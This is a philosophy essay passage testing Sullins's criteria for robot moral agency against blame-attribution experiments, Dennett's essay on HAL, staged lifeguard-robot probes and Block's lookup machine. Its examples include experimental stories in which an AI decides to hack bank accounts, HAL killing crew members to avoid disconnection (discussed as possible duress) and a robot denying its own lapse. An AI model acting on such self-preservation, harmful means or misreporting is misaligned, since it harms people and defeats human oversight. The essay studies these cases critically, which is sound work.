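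In an interview afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than a human who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change. According to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), some students had accused Robovie of lying or cheating.

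Robovie was a telerobot. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) explain in *Coding Manual for the Study* that somebody in another location controlled its speech and movement. Ackerman notes in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that, as far as the students knew, they were talking to an autonomous machine. So about 26 of the 40 students blamed a machine that fails Sullins's autonomy test.

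The students who called Robovie a liar were partly right, because someone had decided to cheat them. But they attributed the deception to the robot, when it came from the researchers who wrote the script. An observer can therefore correctly judge that behaviour is intentional but mistake whose intention it is, which is a good reason to apply the autonomy test first.

The interviewer eventually told the students about the operator, but the coding manual records only whether the news surprised them. Asking about blame again would have been more useful. If most students had then stopped blaming Robovie, we would know that their judgement had depended on a false belief about who was in control.

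The 65% also needs some caution because Robovie was scripted to claim responsibility for the score, so the students had heard the robot call itself responsible before anyone asked them whether it was. The sample was also small, and the students had met Robovie but only imagined the human and the vending machine.

### Guilty minds and a poisonous fertiliser

When participants read a story about a robot, they don't see its face or hear its voice. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions many people fell ill, and in the other half heavy rain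 diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one version and answered questions on seven-point scales.

People thought the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They also judged all three to have similar levels of knowledge and of desire to pollute. Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, mainly in the versions where people fell ill.

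Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when harm is real, people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they play down the robot's guilt. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is thin, because the difference was only just significant for the robot that knew (p = 0.047) and not significant for the robot that didn't (p = 0.078).

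It also failed to reappear in a second experiment by the same two philosophers. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 people a similar story in which Jarvis was always a robot and was always aware of a 20% risk of pollution. Whether anybody fell ill made no significant difference to how much they blamed it. This time the experiment varied what the robot could do:

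- The simple robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health, and it could not reason about what people think and feel.
- The middle robot had the missing concepts and could form and test hypotheses about people's mental states, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
- The advanced robot also had something analogous to emotions.

Participants blamed the simple robot much less than the other two and were much less willing to say it knew it was putting people's health at risk. They treated the middle and advanced robots alike. Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame, but the middle robot had both theory of mind and the concepts of pollution and health, which the simple robot lacked. Perhaps the concepts were enough, since nobody can knowingly endanger people's health without some idea of what health is. Testing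 a robot with those concepts but no theory of mind would distinguish the two explanations.

Participants thought it more reckless and more wrong for the company to put the simple robot in charge than the sophisticated one. They also tended to blame the company more for this, though the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart read this as a sign that blame moves from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. A simpler reading is that it is careless to put a robot that doesn't understand poison in charge of it, and we would criticise a company in the same way for hiring an incompetent farm manager.

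### Newer experiments on AI agents

Two papers from 2026 report experiments on AI agents and generative AI, not robots. They matter here because language models now control robots too.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments, each with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In every story somebody hacks into bank accounts, but the stories differ in who decides to do it and who carries it out. Participants rated the human and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. The table gives average blame from two of the experiments.

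| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

The AI does the hacking in each of the first three rows, but participants blamed it far less when a human had ordered the hacking. Ordinary observers therefore seem to care about something close to Sullins's autonomy test. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made no further difference, so for these participants it was apparently enough that the AI had chosen the harmful means.

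People also hold humans to a higher standard than AIs in the same role. Participants gave a score of 87 to a human who hacked on an AI's orders and 47 to an AI that hacked on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse.

Another experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the human had asked only for money, this description lowered average blame for the human from 50 to 28, even though the human had done the same thing. An assessor who splits a robot into model and body may therefore change how a panel judges the robot's owner. However, all five experiments used variations on one story, so the exact numbers may not apply to a robot that drops a patient.

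Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as the loss of a business's data. They divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI a share in at least one of their two cases. One juror gave it 65% because it had deleted important data without checking with anybody. Another gave it a smaller share because it was up to the company to teach it better.

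The figure is much lower than Robovie's 65%, perhaps partly because the question took a different form. Students could hold Robovie accountable without reducing anyone else's blame, but jurors had to take the AI's share of the blame from a person or a company. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) makes a related point about its own experiments on owners and their property, suggesting that people who see harm look for someone to blame and may settle on a single candidate if it is the only one available.

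### What raises and lowers attributions

Looking more human does not always make a robot attract more blame. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. When the agent refused, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but blamed machines that looked more mechanical even more. Whether people blame machines more than humans also depends on the setting. According to *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

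Small details of movement also affect how people judge a robot. In an experiment from *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026), people watched five-second videos of a robot bumping into a cardboard cube. On items about causing things, they gave the robot an average of 67 out of 100 if the cube moved and 37 if it didn't. But they rated the robot that stopped at the cube as more sensitive to its context. Neither video showed what the robot was for or what it could detect.

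What people hear about a robot can change how they see it. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in early brain responses to its face. Technical information can have a similar effect. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Shank and DeSanti in which information about a system's algorithm made people more inclined to see mental states in it and to blame it. The simple and middle versions of Jarvis show that the effect of a technical description depends heavily on its content.

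Culture may also affect these judgments, as Marchesi and colleagues expect, but none of the main experiments here was designed to compare cultures. Their participants were Italian speakers, Americans and Britons.

### Do people mean it literally?

When someone says that a robot knew it was doing harm, they might mean it literally, as they would about a person. They might also be speaking loosely, as people do about thermostats, or blaming the company that made the robot.

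Stuart and Kneer tested whether people ascribe knowledge to robots only as a figure of speech. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis *knew* about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people were speaking figuratively, they should prefer the cautious wordings for the robot but not for the human. Participants did not show this pattern, so Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do ascribe knowledge to robots.

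This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated each wording separately. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so they could accept the cautious wording, that the robot has information, without rejecting the bolder one, that it knows. It would have been better to make them choose between the two. Half of them had also read in the story that "Jarvis knows this", and may just have been repeating it.

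The second Jarvis experiment partly answers that worry. Its story said that every version of the robot was aware of the risk of pollution, but people were still reluctant to say that the simple version knew it was endangering anyone's health. They seem to have worked out what the robot could know with the concepts it had, which people don't usually do when they are only speaking figuratively.

The remaining explanation, that blaming the AI is shorthand for blaming the company, does not fit at least some of the jurors. After the first round, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. If the AI had been standing in for the company, its share should have gone to the company. In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Much of this could be arithmetic, since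 a juror who scales up everyone's share in proportion also gives more to the victim. But in 26 of the 95 cases where we can allow for this, the user or the victim still received more than a proportional share.

People seem able to blame a machine literally without believing it has an inner life. Ackerman reports that 65% of Robovie's students held it accountable, though half thought it was conscious and only about 30% thought it had emotions. How much fault the jurors gave the AI was almost unrelated to how much they thought AI systems could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). But the jurors were asked about the systems they use every day, not the AI in the case, which weakens the result. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Banks in which people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike, yet about 60% said no when asked directly whether a particular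 robot had a mind.

Many people, then, probably do mean that the robot knew, and that it deserves some blame, without meaning that it feels anything. This is quite close to Sullins's own position and gives him some support if the question is what people ordinarily count as blameworthy, but it doesn't show that they are right. "Blame" may also cover several things. The title of Lee, Ruijten and colleagues' 2021 paper, *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, suggests that people may punish a robot without blaming it. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, point out that blame gives an offender a reason not to repeat the offence. Even sincere blame can therefore regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn from it.

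### Whose judgement should an assessor use?

*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute, and warns that attributing too much agency encourages people to shift responsibility onto the system. An assessor needs to make the same distinction, because Robovie would still have been a telerobot even if all 40 students had blamed it.

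The observers who count should at least know who was controlling the robot, which the students did not know. They should also know what it could detect and what its makers had already decided. They need not be engineers, since a nurse who has worked beside the robot for months may predict its behavior better than an engineer who knows the software well but has never watched it with a patient. It seems fairer to choose observers by how well they predict. The assessor can ask each of them what the robot will do in situations they haven't seen, and give more weight to those who turn out to be right. This also fits the better reading of the intentionality test, on which attributing an intention to the robot has to improve our predictions.

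To reduce the influence of appearance, the assessor can show different groups the same behaviour in different forms, such as a video of a humanoid, an animation of a plain box and a written log. The robot should have no name, and the assessor should cut anything it says about being sorry or responsible, at least until the third test, where such remarks may be relevant. If the groups disagree, the difference comes from the presentation and shouldn't count for or against the robot. A humanoid's gaze may show what it has detected, so the log should state that information outright. Otherwise, its readers would be judging a robot that seems to have detected less.

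The questions should let observers answer that they can't tell, which the slider in the iCub study didn't clearly allow. Observers should also judge the robot, the operator, the owner and the manufacturer, first separately and then by dividing the blame among them. If the robot gets a lot of blame when judged separately but almost none when the blame is divided, the assessor should report both results.

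## Does the robot act as if it has duties to others?

A robot can act on purpose and knowingly help people without showing any sign that it thinks it owes them anything. The kitchen robot that moved a hot pan away from a toddler may simply have wanted the child to be safe. Sullins's third test requires more than this, but his article describes the test in ways that are not equivalent.

### The job, the belief and the understanding

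Sullins asks whether the robot is in a position of responsibility, which seems to be a question about its job. In explaining the question, he adds that the robot's behaviour must make sense to us only if we ascribe to it a "belief" that it has a duty, though such beliefs can be "merely apparent". For a robot nurse, he also asks for programming so complex that the machine "understands its role" in what the health care system owes the patient.

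Suppose a hotel replaces its pool lifeguard with a wall-mounted machine that throws a float at anything that thrashes about. If having the lifeguard's job is enough to pass the test, the machine passes, even though we can explain what it does without mentioning beliefs or duties.

The hotel then tries a robot that patrols. It walks round the slide to see behind it, counts heads, and calls everyone out of the water when it hears thunder. Guests who watched the robot for a week would find it hard to describe its behaviour without saying that it thinks it has to look after the swimmers. But when paramedics come to treat a swimmer, the robot keeps pushing in front of them, because it doesn't recognise that anyone else is responsible for the swimmer too. A robot that understood its role would step aside, tell them how long the swimmer had been under water, and go back to watching the others.

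Having a job can't be enough to pass the responsibility test, or a smoke alarm would pass whenever a hotel relied on it. A job doesn't seem necessary either. A luggage robot that dropped its bags to pull a drowning child out of the pool would be acting as if it had a duty, though nobody had made it a lifeguard. Sullins joins the role and the belief with "and", so strictly the luggage robot fails. It seems better to treat a role as the usual source of duties and not as a condition of having them.

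The belief reading risks a different problem, repeating the intentionality test, because wanting the swimmers to be safe would explain nearly everything the patroller does. A belief in a duty adds something only if it explains behaviour that this want does not. A duty is owed to particular people at particular times, so a lifeguard who has one can leave when the next lifeguard arrives, while somebody who only wants swimmers to be safe has just as much reason to go and watch the pool next door. A lifeguard who looks away for two minutes has failed in a duty even if nobody gets hurt. If the robot reports such a lapse and apologises to the parents, wanting the swimmers to be safe doesn't fully explain why.

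Sullins probably intends the most demanding reading for full moral agents. In the abstract of his article, he asks for behaviour that shows an understanding of responsibility, so he treats behaviour as evidence of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernd Stahl argues that computers cannot understand the meaning of the information they process, because an agent can grasp moral statements only by sharing the form of life in which they have meaning. Sullins would presumably reply that apparent understanding is enough, though whether that reply is justified is a separate question.

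He speaks of a responsibility to "some other moral agent(s)", but a lifeguard also has duties to toddlers, who are not moral agents. However his test is interpreted, it should cover duties to anyone the robot could wrong.

### Responsible in which sense?

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. Johnson, in *Responsibility*, quotes a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which is *role responsibility*. His drinking was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is *causal responsibility*. He said the winter storms were responsible, and storms can cause a shipwreck, though nobody can blame them for it. The courts held him responsible for the loss of life and property, which is *liability*.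 His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities without which it would be unfair to blame him.

*Answerability* is closer to what a moral test needs. An agent is answerable if others can properly demand that it account for what it did. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds in both Hart and Aristotle the idea that such an agent must be able to understand the considerations that bear on its action and to direct its own behaviour.

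Suppose the float-thrower jams and a swimmer drowns. Throwing the float was its job, and its failure was one cause of the death. The manufacturer may have to pay compensation, and under strict liability it may have to pay even if it did everything possible to make the machine safe. But nobody can demand an explanation from the float-thrower, although an engineer might read its log. So neither the robot's part in causing the harm nor somebody else's payment settles whether the robot is answerable. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Nissenbaum similarly advised keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate.

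Hart's captain also shows a fault in Sullins's test. He is clearly a moral agent, yet we can explain his drinking without assuming he believed he had a duty to his passengers. If a robot must behave dutifully to pass the test, then a robot that neglects people is not a moral agent and can never be to blame for the neglect.

We can resolve this by considering more of what the agent does. The captain always insisted that the storms sank his ship, an excuse that makes sense only if he knew he was supposed to keep it afloat. Excuses and cover-ups, like good service, can therefore be evidence that an agent recognises a duty.

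### Deep Blue's win and HAL's crime

Dennett asks for more than a belief in a duty. His essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) deals with credit as well as blame. He credits Deep Blue with beating Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match because it found the winning attack itself, including a pawn capture that its designers would not have risked. We may congratulate the designers too, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers.

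Deep Blue is an intentional system, but Dennett thinks being the responsible opponent in a chess game falls well short of full moral responsibility. He imagines a grandmaster who deliberately loses a game to save a life or keep a promise. We might blame a human player who failed to do this, but Deep Blue has no information about anything beyond the board.

To act in the wider world, Deep Blue would need much richer senses and a way to process their input in real time. It would then have so many projects to manage that it would need to monitor its own thinking for bad habits and oversights. That would make it a *higher-order* intentional system, one that has beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that moral responsibility requires this. Deep Blue does keep track of its own search to some extent, since it doesn't explore the same branch twice, but its designers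 fixed that policy in advance. It can't discuss the themes in its play, or criticise and change how it evaluates positions.

HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills most of the crew, can reflect on its own mental states. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the problem it faces, so it recognizes that the situation is new as well as responding to it. It complains that it cannot put certain stories about the mission out of its mind. It also assures Dave, the surviving astronaut, of its enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett cannot tell whether this is sincere. He thinks higher-order intentionality brings this uncertainty with it, because only something that can mean what it says can be insincere.

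HAL would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing to people. Dennett thinks the only practical way to get this knowledge is years of learning in a body, although engineers could then make thousands of copies of the result. He thinks somebody could in principle write the same system by hand, including false memories of a childhood, and it would have the same moral standing as the original. He disagrees here with Hakli and Mäkelä, who think an agent's history matters in itself. Dennett requires only a little empathy, since we don't excuse people merely because they are bad at imagining how others feel. He doesn't require guilt or remorse, because the legal idea of a guilty mind covers cold-blooded killers and would also cover Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*.

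It is not obvious why responsibility should require beliefs about beliefs. The story about Deep Blue only explains why a capable machine would probably have them. To support the requirement, Dennett's draft cites his 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood". But Sullins denies that moral agents must be persons, so he could fairly ask why he should accept a condition from that essay.

The lifeguard example suggests a reason, independent of personhood, why a robot would need to understand its own beliefs and desires. Suppose the robot thought a struggling boy was playing. To own up to this, it has to recognise that it held a false belief. And if it tends to do whatever the manager asks, then when the manager asks it to leave its post, it can stay only by treating that tendency as something to resist. An agent with no grasp of its own beliefs and desires could still protect people, but it could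 not correct itself when it was the source of the danger. On this argument, Sullins's requirement that a robot understand its role already includes much of what Dennett requires.

### What could still clear HAL

Sullins summarises Dennett as arguing that a machine like HAL can be considered a murderer, but Dennett spends the last part of his essay preparing HAL's defence.

HAL might have gone insane. If it has states that work like emotions, a blown fuse or the stress of the mission could have unbalanced them. Dennett thinks that confirming such a diagnosis should reduce HAL's responsibility just as it would a human's. HAL might also have undergone something like brainwashing, since its makers trained it specially for this mission. Dennett suggests that training becomes brainwashing when the agent loses the ability to think for itself. He takes this ability to mean being "moved by reasons",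 or open to new evidence and persuasion. The only sign that HAL had lost it is its mistake, which Dennett finds unconvincing because any program that takes short cuts to save time will sometimes be wrong.

This lets an assessor look for brainwashing without knowing the robot's history, but not everyone would accept it. Beth, the philosopher whose dean secretly had her values replaced, might still listen to evidence and argument as well as anybody. By Dennett's criterion she can think for herself, but Mele says she is not autonomous.

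Dennett also considers whether HAL acted under duress, since Dave was about to disconnect it. Dennett calls the disconnection assault rather than murder, because Dave only removed the memory units and somebody could have put them back. But HAL may not have known that it could be restored, and so may have thought it was defending its life. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it.

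These excuses are different from saying that HAL was never a moral agent. An insanity plea would make no sense for the float-thrower, which cannot recognise duties at all. An assessor should record whether a robot failed because it cannot recognise duties or because of a temporary fault. A lifeguard robot that ignores a swimmer after a faulty update may have passed the test the week before, and may pass again when an engineer reverses the update.

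### Four probes and what would count as passing

The table lists situations an assessor could stage at the hotel pool to apply the test, using actors or dummies where there would be any danger.

| Probe | Situation | Passing response | Failing response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a duty nobody listed | Someone breaks a bottle beside the pool, and the robot's instructions cover only people in the water | It keeps barefoot children away, calls a cleaner and goes on watching the water | It watches the water while a child walks towards the glass |
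| Refusing an improper order | The manager tells it to leave the swimmers and carry suitcases | It stays until somebody takes over or the pool is empty, and explains why | It goes at once |
| Giving reasons | A guest asks why it ordered a boy out of the pool | It says that his lips are blue, and lets him back in on learning that he has been eating blue sweets | It says "safety policy" and keeps him out whatever anyone tells it |
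| Admitting and repairing a failure | It looked away for two minutes and a girl swallowed water | It reports the lapse unasked, gets someone to check on her and finds a better place to stand | It denies the lapse, or apologises and stands in the same place the next day |

For the broken glass, the assessor has to check the robot's training as well as its written instructions. If the makers trained the robot on hundreds of scenes with broken bottles, they effectively listed the duty, even if the instructions don't mention it.

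*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) gives a reason to expect robots to do badly on this probe. Following Aristotle, Yang argues that we notice what matters morally partly through fear, pity and shame, so an agent without feelings would miss it. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, which the probe can test. If a robot keeps noticing what matters morally without any sign of feelings, Yang would have to say that it is doing something other than moral perception.

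The refusal probe needs a control, because a robot that refused every order would pass it. The assessor should also give an order that sounds odd but is proper, such as closing the pool on a sunny afternoon because of a chemical leak, and check that the robot obeys.

If designers made refusal impossible, it would be unfair to conclude from a robot's obedience that it has no sense of duty. Yang suggests that if an artificial agent objects to an order, explains what is wrong and proposes an alternative, but still has to carry the order out, we should excuse it as we would a person acting under coercion. This is right if the robot cannot disobey. But if it could have stayed by the pool and gave in because the manager insisted, it is more like an employee who objects to an order and then follows it, whom we don't usually excuse. The assessor therefore needs to find out from the engineers whether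 the robot could have refused and, if it couldn't, judge it by its objection.

*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment with a real robot that questions orders. The robot helps to lay a table and speaks its "thoughts" aloud. When a user called Bill asks it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, it wonders whether he is ignorant of the rule or testing it. It then asks whether he really wants to break etiquette, and does as he wants if he says yes. Giving way is reasonable because a misplaced knife wrongs nobody, so the example shows that the robot can detect a broken rule but is weak evidence about duties. The robot also retrieves its sentences one by one from memory, where they were stored for this event. It says that the knife is dangerous, then concludes that a knife can't hurt a robot. If it had a duty to Bill, it would also have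 considered whether the knife could hurt him.

Because of stored sentences like these, a test of the robot's reasons has to include a change in the facts. If the robot really ordered the boy out because his lips were blue, learning about the sweets should change its mind, but learning that his father is a friend of the manager should not.

HAL fails the last probe, since Arthur C. Clarke wrote that HAL had begun to make mistakes and would have denied it. Philosophers disagree about how much a robot must do to pass. The older Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes John Snapper's argument that computers can make deliberate choices but are not morally responsible for them, because they cannot have the right attitude to them afterwards, such as regret. Dennett's remarks about Spock suggest otherwise. This disagreement doesn't affect the probe if it requires only admission and repair, which the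 victim needs in any case. Repair is stronger evidence than admission, since an apology requires no sacrifice from the robot and its makers can easily write one.

The assessor should report the results separately. The patroller might deal with the glass and report its lapses, which would support the view that it believes it has a duty. But if it also left to carry suitcases whenever the manager asked, it would not understand the limits of the manager's authority, and so would not fully understand its role.

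### Artificial phronesis and the 2006 standard

In a later work, *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins also asks for *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which none of the three questions mentions. He describes it as the skill of quickly picking out the few right actions in a social situation from the many wrong ones. Most people have this skill, he says, but need practice to master it. It does not consist of rules such as "in situation x, always do y". Sullins argues that nobody meets the same important situation twice, so information about the past is never wholly sufficient. Robots have only their programming and machine learning to rely on, and if phronesis cannot come from those, he says, they will never have meaningful relations with people. He hopes that John Dewey's attempt to ground phronesis in nature might make it possible for other kinds of agent.

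The argument from novelty is weaker than it seems. If people need practice to become wise, their experience must help them in new situations. A robot's training might help it in the same way, though we would have to test how far it does. Groff and Symons (2023) are more doubtful about what they call artificial wisdom, because they think full virtue, as Aristotle understood it, resists straightforwardly algorithmic treatment.

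Sullins (2020), in *Artificial Phronēsis*, says that machines must have a functional equivalent of practical wisdom to be "human equivalent moral agents", though he takes no position on whether they will ever have practical wisdom itself. Such agents would have to act ethically in new situations that call for creative solutions. He calls this a very high bar, says real systems will fall far short of it for the foreseeable future, and warns about building a "seemingly ethical simulacrum".

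This is best read as raising the 2006 standard, not replacing it. Sullins does not withdraw the three questions there, and a functional equivalent of wisdom still depends on what the system can do, not on what it is like inside. But under the 2006 standard, a robot that passed all three tests was a full moral agent and, it seems, our moral equal. Now it would also need practical wisdom to be equivalent to a human. Either the responsibility test was always meant to include practical wisdom, which would fit the demand that the robot understand its role, or passing the three tests is no longer enough for the highest status.

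Sullins's warning about a simulacrum seems like a bigger change, because he had earlier accepted merely apparent beliefs. The warning is compatible with that view if a simulacrum is a system that behaves well in familiar situations but badly in new ones, since its behaviour would still reveal what it is. If he means a system that behaves perfectly and only lacks real judgement, he has given up the earlier view.

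Sullins's later work is another sign that the standard has risen. In 2006 Sullins wrote that a robot's "beliefs, or programs" only had to move it to act when it met a moral problem. A lifeguard robot programmed to do its duty could have met that standard. Yang reports that Sullins has since sorted machines into three groups: ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have ethical consequences; artificial ethical agents, which apply standards that people have given them; and artificial moral agents, which can guide their own moral deliberation. In this scheme the lifeguard robot looks like an artificial ethical agent, and its designers would keep the ultimate moral responsibility.

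The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks nobody will build artificial phronesis, or practical wisdom, in the foreseeable future. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, she still defends it as an ideal that can keep engineers from settling for crude rules. Her example of the closest approach is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which she says has no grasp of the world outside its game. The comparison was fair when she made it, but it has little bearing on robots that take spoken instructions and work in kitchens.

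Sullins has since worked with roboticists in Palermo on robots that voice their reasoning, as the table-laying robot does. *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications* (Chella, Pipitone and Sullins, 2024) presents preliminary tests and the hypothesis that a human and a robot will reach more ethical outcomes together if the robot shares its reasoning. This hypothesis concerns the human and robot as a team, and the outcomes might improve because hearing the robot hesitate makes the person think again. *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* (Pipitone, Chella and De Caro, 2026) goes further towards wisdom in the robot itself, with a design in which the robot reflects on its actions and refines its judgement through experience.

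For the lifeguard, the higher standard mainly changes how an assessor can use the probes. If the robot has to cope with situations that are new to it, the assessor can use the broken bottle only once. After that, the robot's makers can add broken bottles to the training data, and the assessor needs a new probe.

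## Does passing the three tests show a capacity or only its appearance?

Suppose the lifeguard robot passes all three tests. It keeps children away from broken glass, stays at its post when the manager wants it to carry suitcases, and tells the parents about its own lapses. A critic could accept that it does these things and still say that it only behaves like a moral agent.

The critic is relying on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A robot shows moral performance if it does the right things. It has moral competence if it does them because of the considerations that make them right. The charge against Sullins is that he conflates the two:

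1. A robot passes the three tests by behaving in certain ways.
2. Something without the capacities of a moral agent could behave in all those ways.
3. So a robot that passes the three tests may not be a moral agent.

Premise 1 fits the tests of intentionality and responsibility, since Sullins accepts intentions and beliefs that are merely apparent. It isn't quite right about autonomy, which depends on who controls the robot and what its makers decided. An observer might watch the robot for years without learning either of these things.

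Sullins considers the view that a robot's apparent morality is an illusion, and sets out to reject it. His tests, however, make it hard to say what the illusion would be. Someone who trusted the lifeguard robot because of its friendly face might change their mind after watching it for a week. But if clever programming makes the robot behave well every day for years, it has all the apparent intentions and beliefs that Sullins requires.

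### A machine with every answer written down

The best-known support for premise 2 is a thought experiment about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagined a machine that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers records every conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster",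 even though it will reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.

Block extends the idea to robots. A robot's cameras and microphones can register only a finite number of sequences of pictures and sounds in a given time. The programmers could therefore, in principle, list every sequence the lifeguard robot might receive during a shift and write next to each what a good lifeguard would do. We can call a robot that follows this list the table robot.

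The table robot would respond correctly to every situation an assessor could stage at the pool, because the programmers would have listed them all. It would also pass the better reading of the intentionality test, since an assessor could predict most of what it does from "it is trying to keep the swimmers safe", which is far shorter than the table.

Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. To apply his example to moral agency, we must also assume that something with no thoughts cannot act because of a moral consideration. Most philosophers would accept this, though someone who agrees with Floridi and Sanders that agency doesn't require a mind might not.

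An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine needs 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*. This reply works against Sullins if Sullins means that passing the tests is what makes something a moral agent, since a single imaginary counterexample would refute that claim. If he is only recommending a good way to judge the robots that engineers can actually build, a machine that cannot be built does not count against him.

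But smaller tables might still be a problem. Block suggests combining a modest table with the sort of tricks Joseph Weizenbaum used in a program that imitated a psychiatrist. The program was only about 200 lines long and worked mainly by picking out key words, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thinks such a hybrid might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose the thread. An afternoon of staged incidents at a pool is also a short test, and a robot might pass it with stored responses to the most likely ones.

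### Whose decisions are in the table?

Block's reason for dismissing his machine closely resembles Sullins's autonomy test. If the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which gives intelligent replies because an intelligent person is talking at the other end. Unlike that person, who has to hear the question, the programmers finished their work before the conversation started.

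In Sullins's terms, the radio is like a telerobot, and the table robot is one whose programmers made every decision in advance. If autonomy from the programmers means that they haven't already made the decision, the table robot fails the autonomy test. It is then a counterexample to the intentionality and responsibility tests taken alone, but not to all three tests together.

This reply doesn't cover every version of the machine. Block points out that the strings could, logically, come into existence by themselves. A robot whose table had formed by a freak accident would behave just as well, but there would be no programmers to credit for its behavior.

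Block also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot do exactly what you would do. Nobody chose its responses in advance either. He thinks it isn't intelligent, because it is only computing trajectories to mimic you, though he admits this takes some discussion. This example is less convincing, because the computer contains a complete working model of a thinking brain, and that model may itself be thinking. The accidental table is a better counterexample to Sullins, although it is hard to trust our intuitions about something so improbable.

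### Can anyone prove it of humans?

Against all such cases, Sullins can reply that nobody can prove strong intentionality of humans either. But we know more about other people than how they behave. Each of us knows from experience that at least one human has thoughts and feelings. Other humans have the same evolutionary origin and very similar brains, so it would be extraordinary if only one human had an inner life. A robot has neither that origin nor such a brain, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence that it has an inner life.

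This is a good reply, but it doesn't imply that a robot must be built like us. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, and that psychologists then discover their minds work very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent. He objects to the lookup machine because it works in one particular unintelligent way, and a system could differ from humans without working that way.

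The human case also leaves it unclear which of the features humans share matters for consciousness. Gudmunsen reports an argument by Peter Carruthers and David Papineau that conscious people have both a certain functional organisation and a certain kind of neural activity, and that nothing in our concept of consciousness decides which of the two it refers to. If this is right, there may be no fact about whether a robot with the organisation but no neurons is conscious. The argument assumes that everything is physical, and it also assumes a disputed theory of how we think about our own experiences.

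Gudmunsen also argues that moral agency should not require consciousness, because we often cannot know whether non-humans are conscious. A theory of moral agency should cover non-humans too, and Gudmunsen compares keeping the consciousness condition to keeping Newtonian mechanics because we know more about it than about quantum mechanics. The comparison doesn't seem right, because Newtonian mechanics makes false predictions about very small particles, while a consciousness condition makes no false predictions about robots. We would be unable to tell which robots satisfy the condition, but it could still be correct, just as a killing can be murder even if nobody ever finds out what the killer intended.

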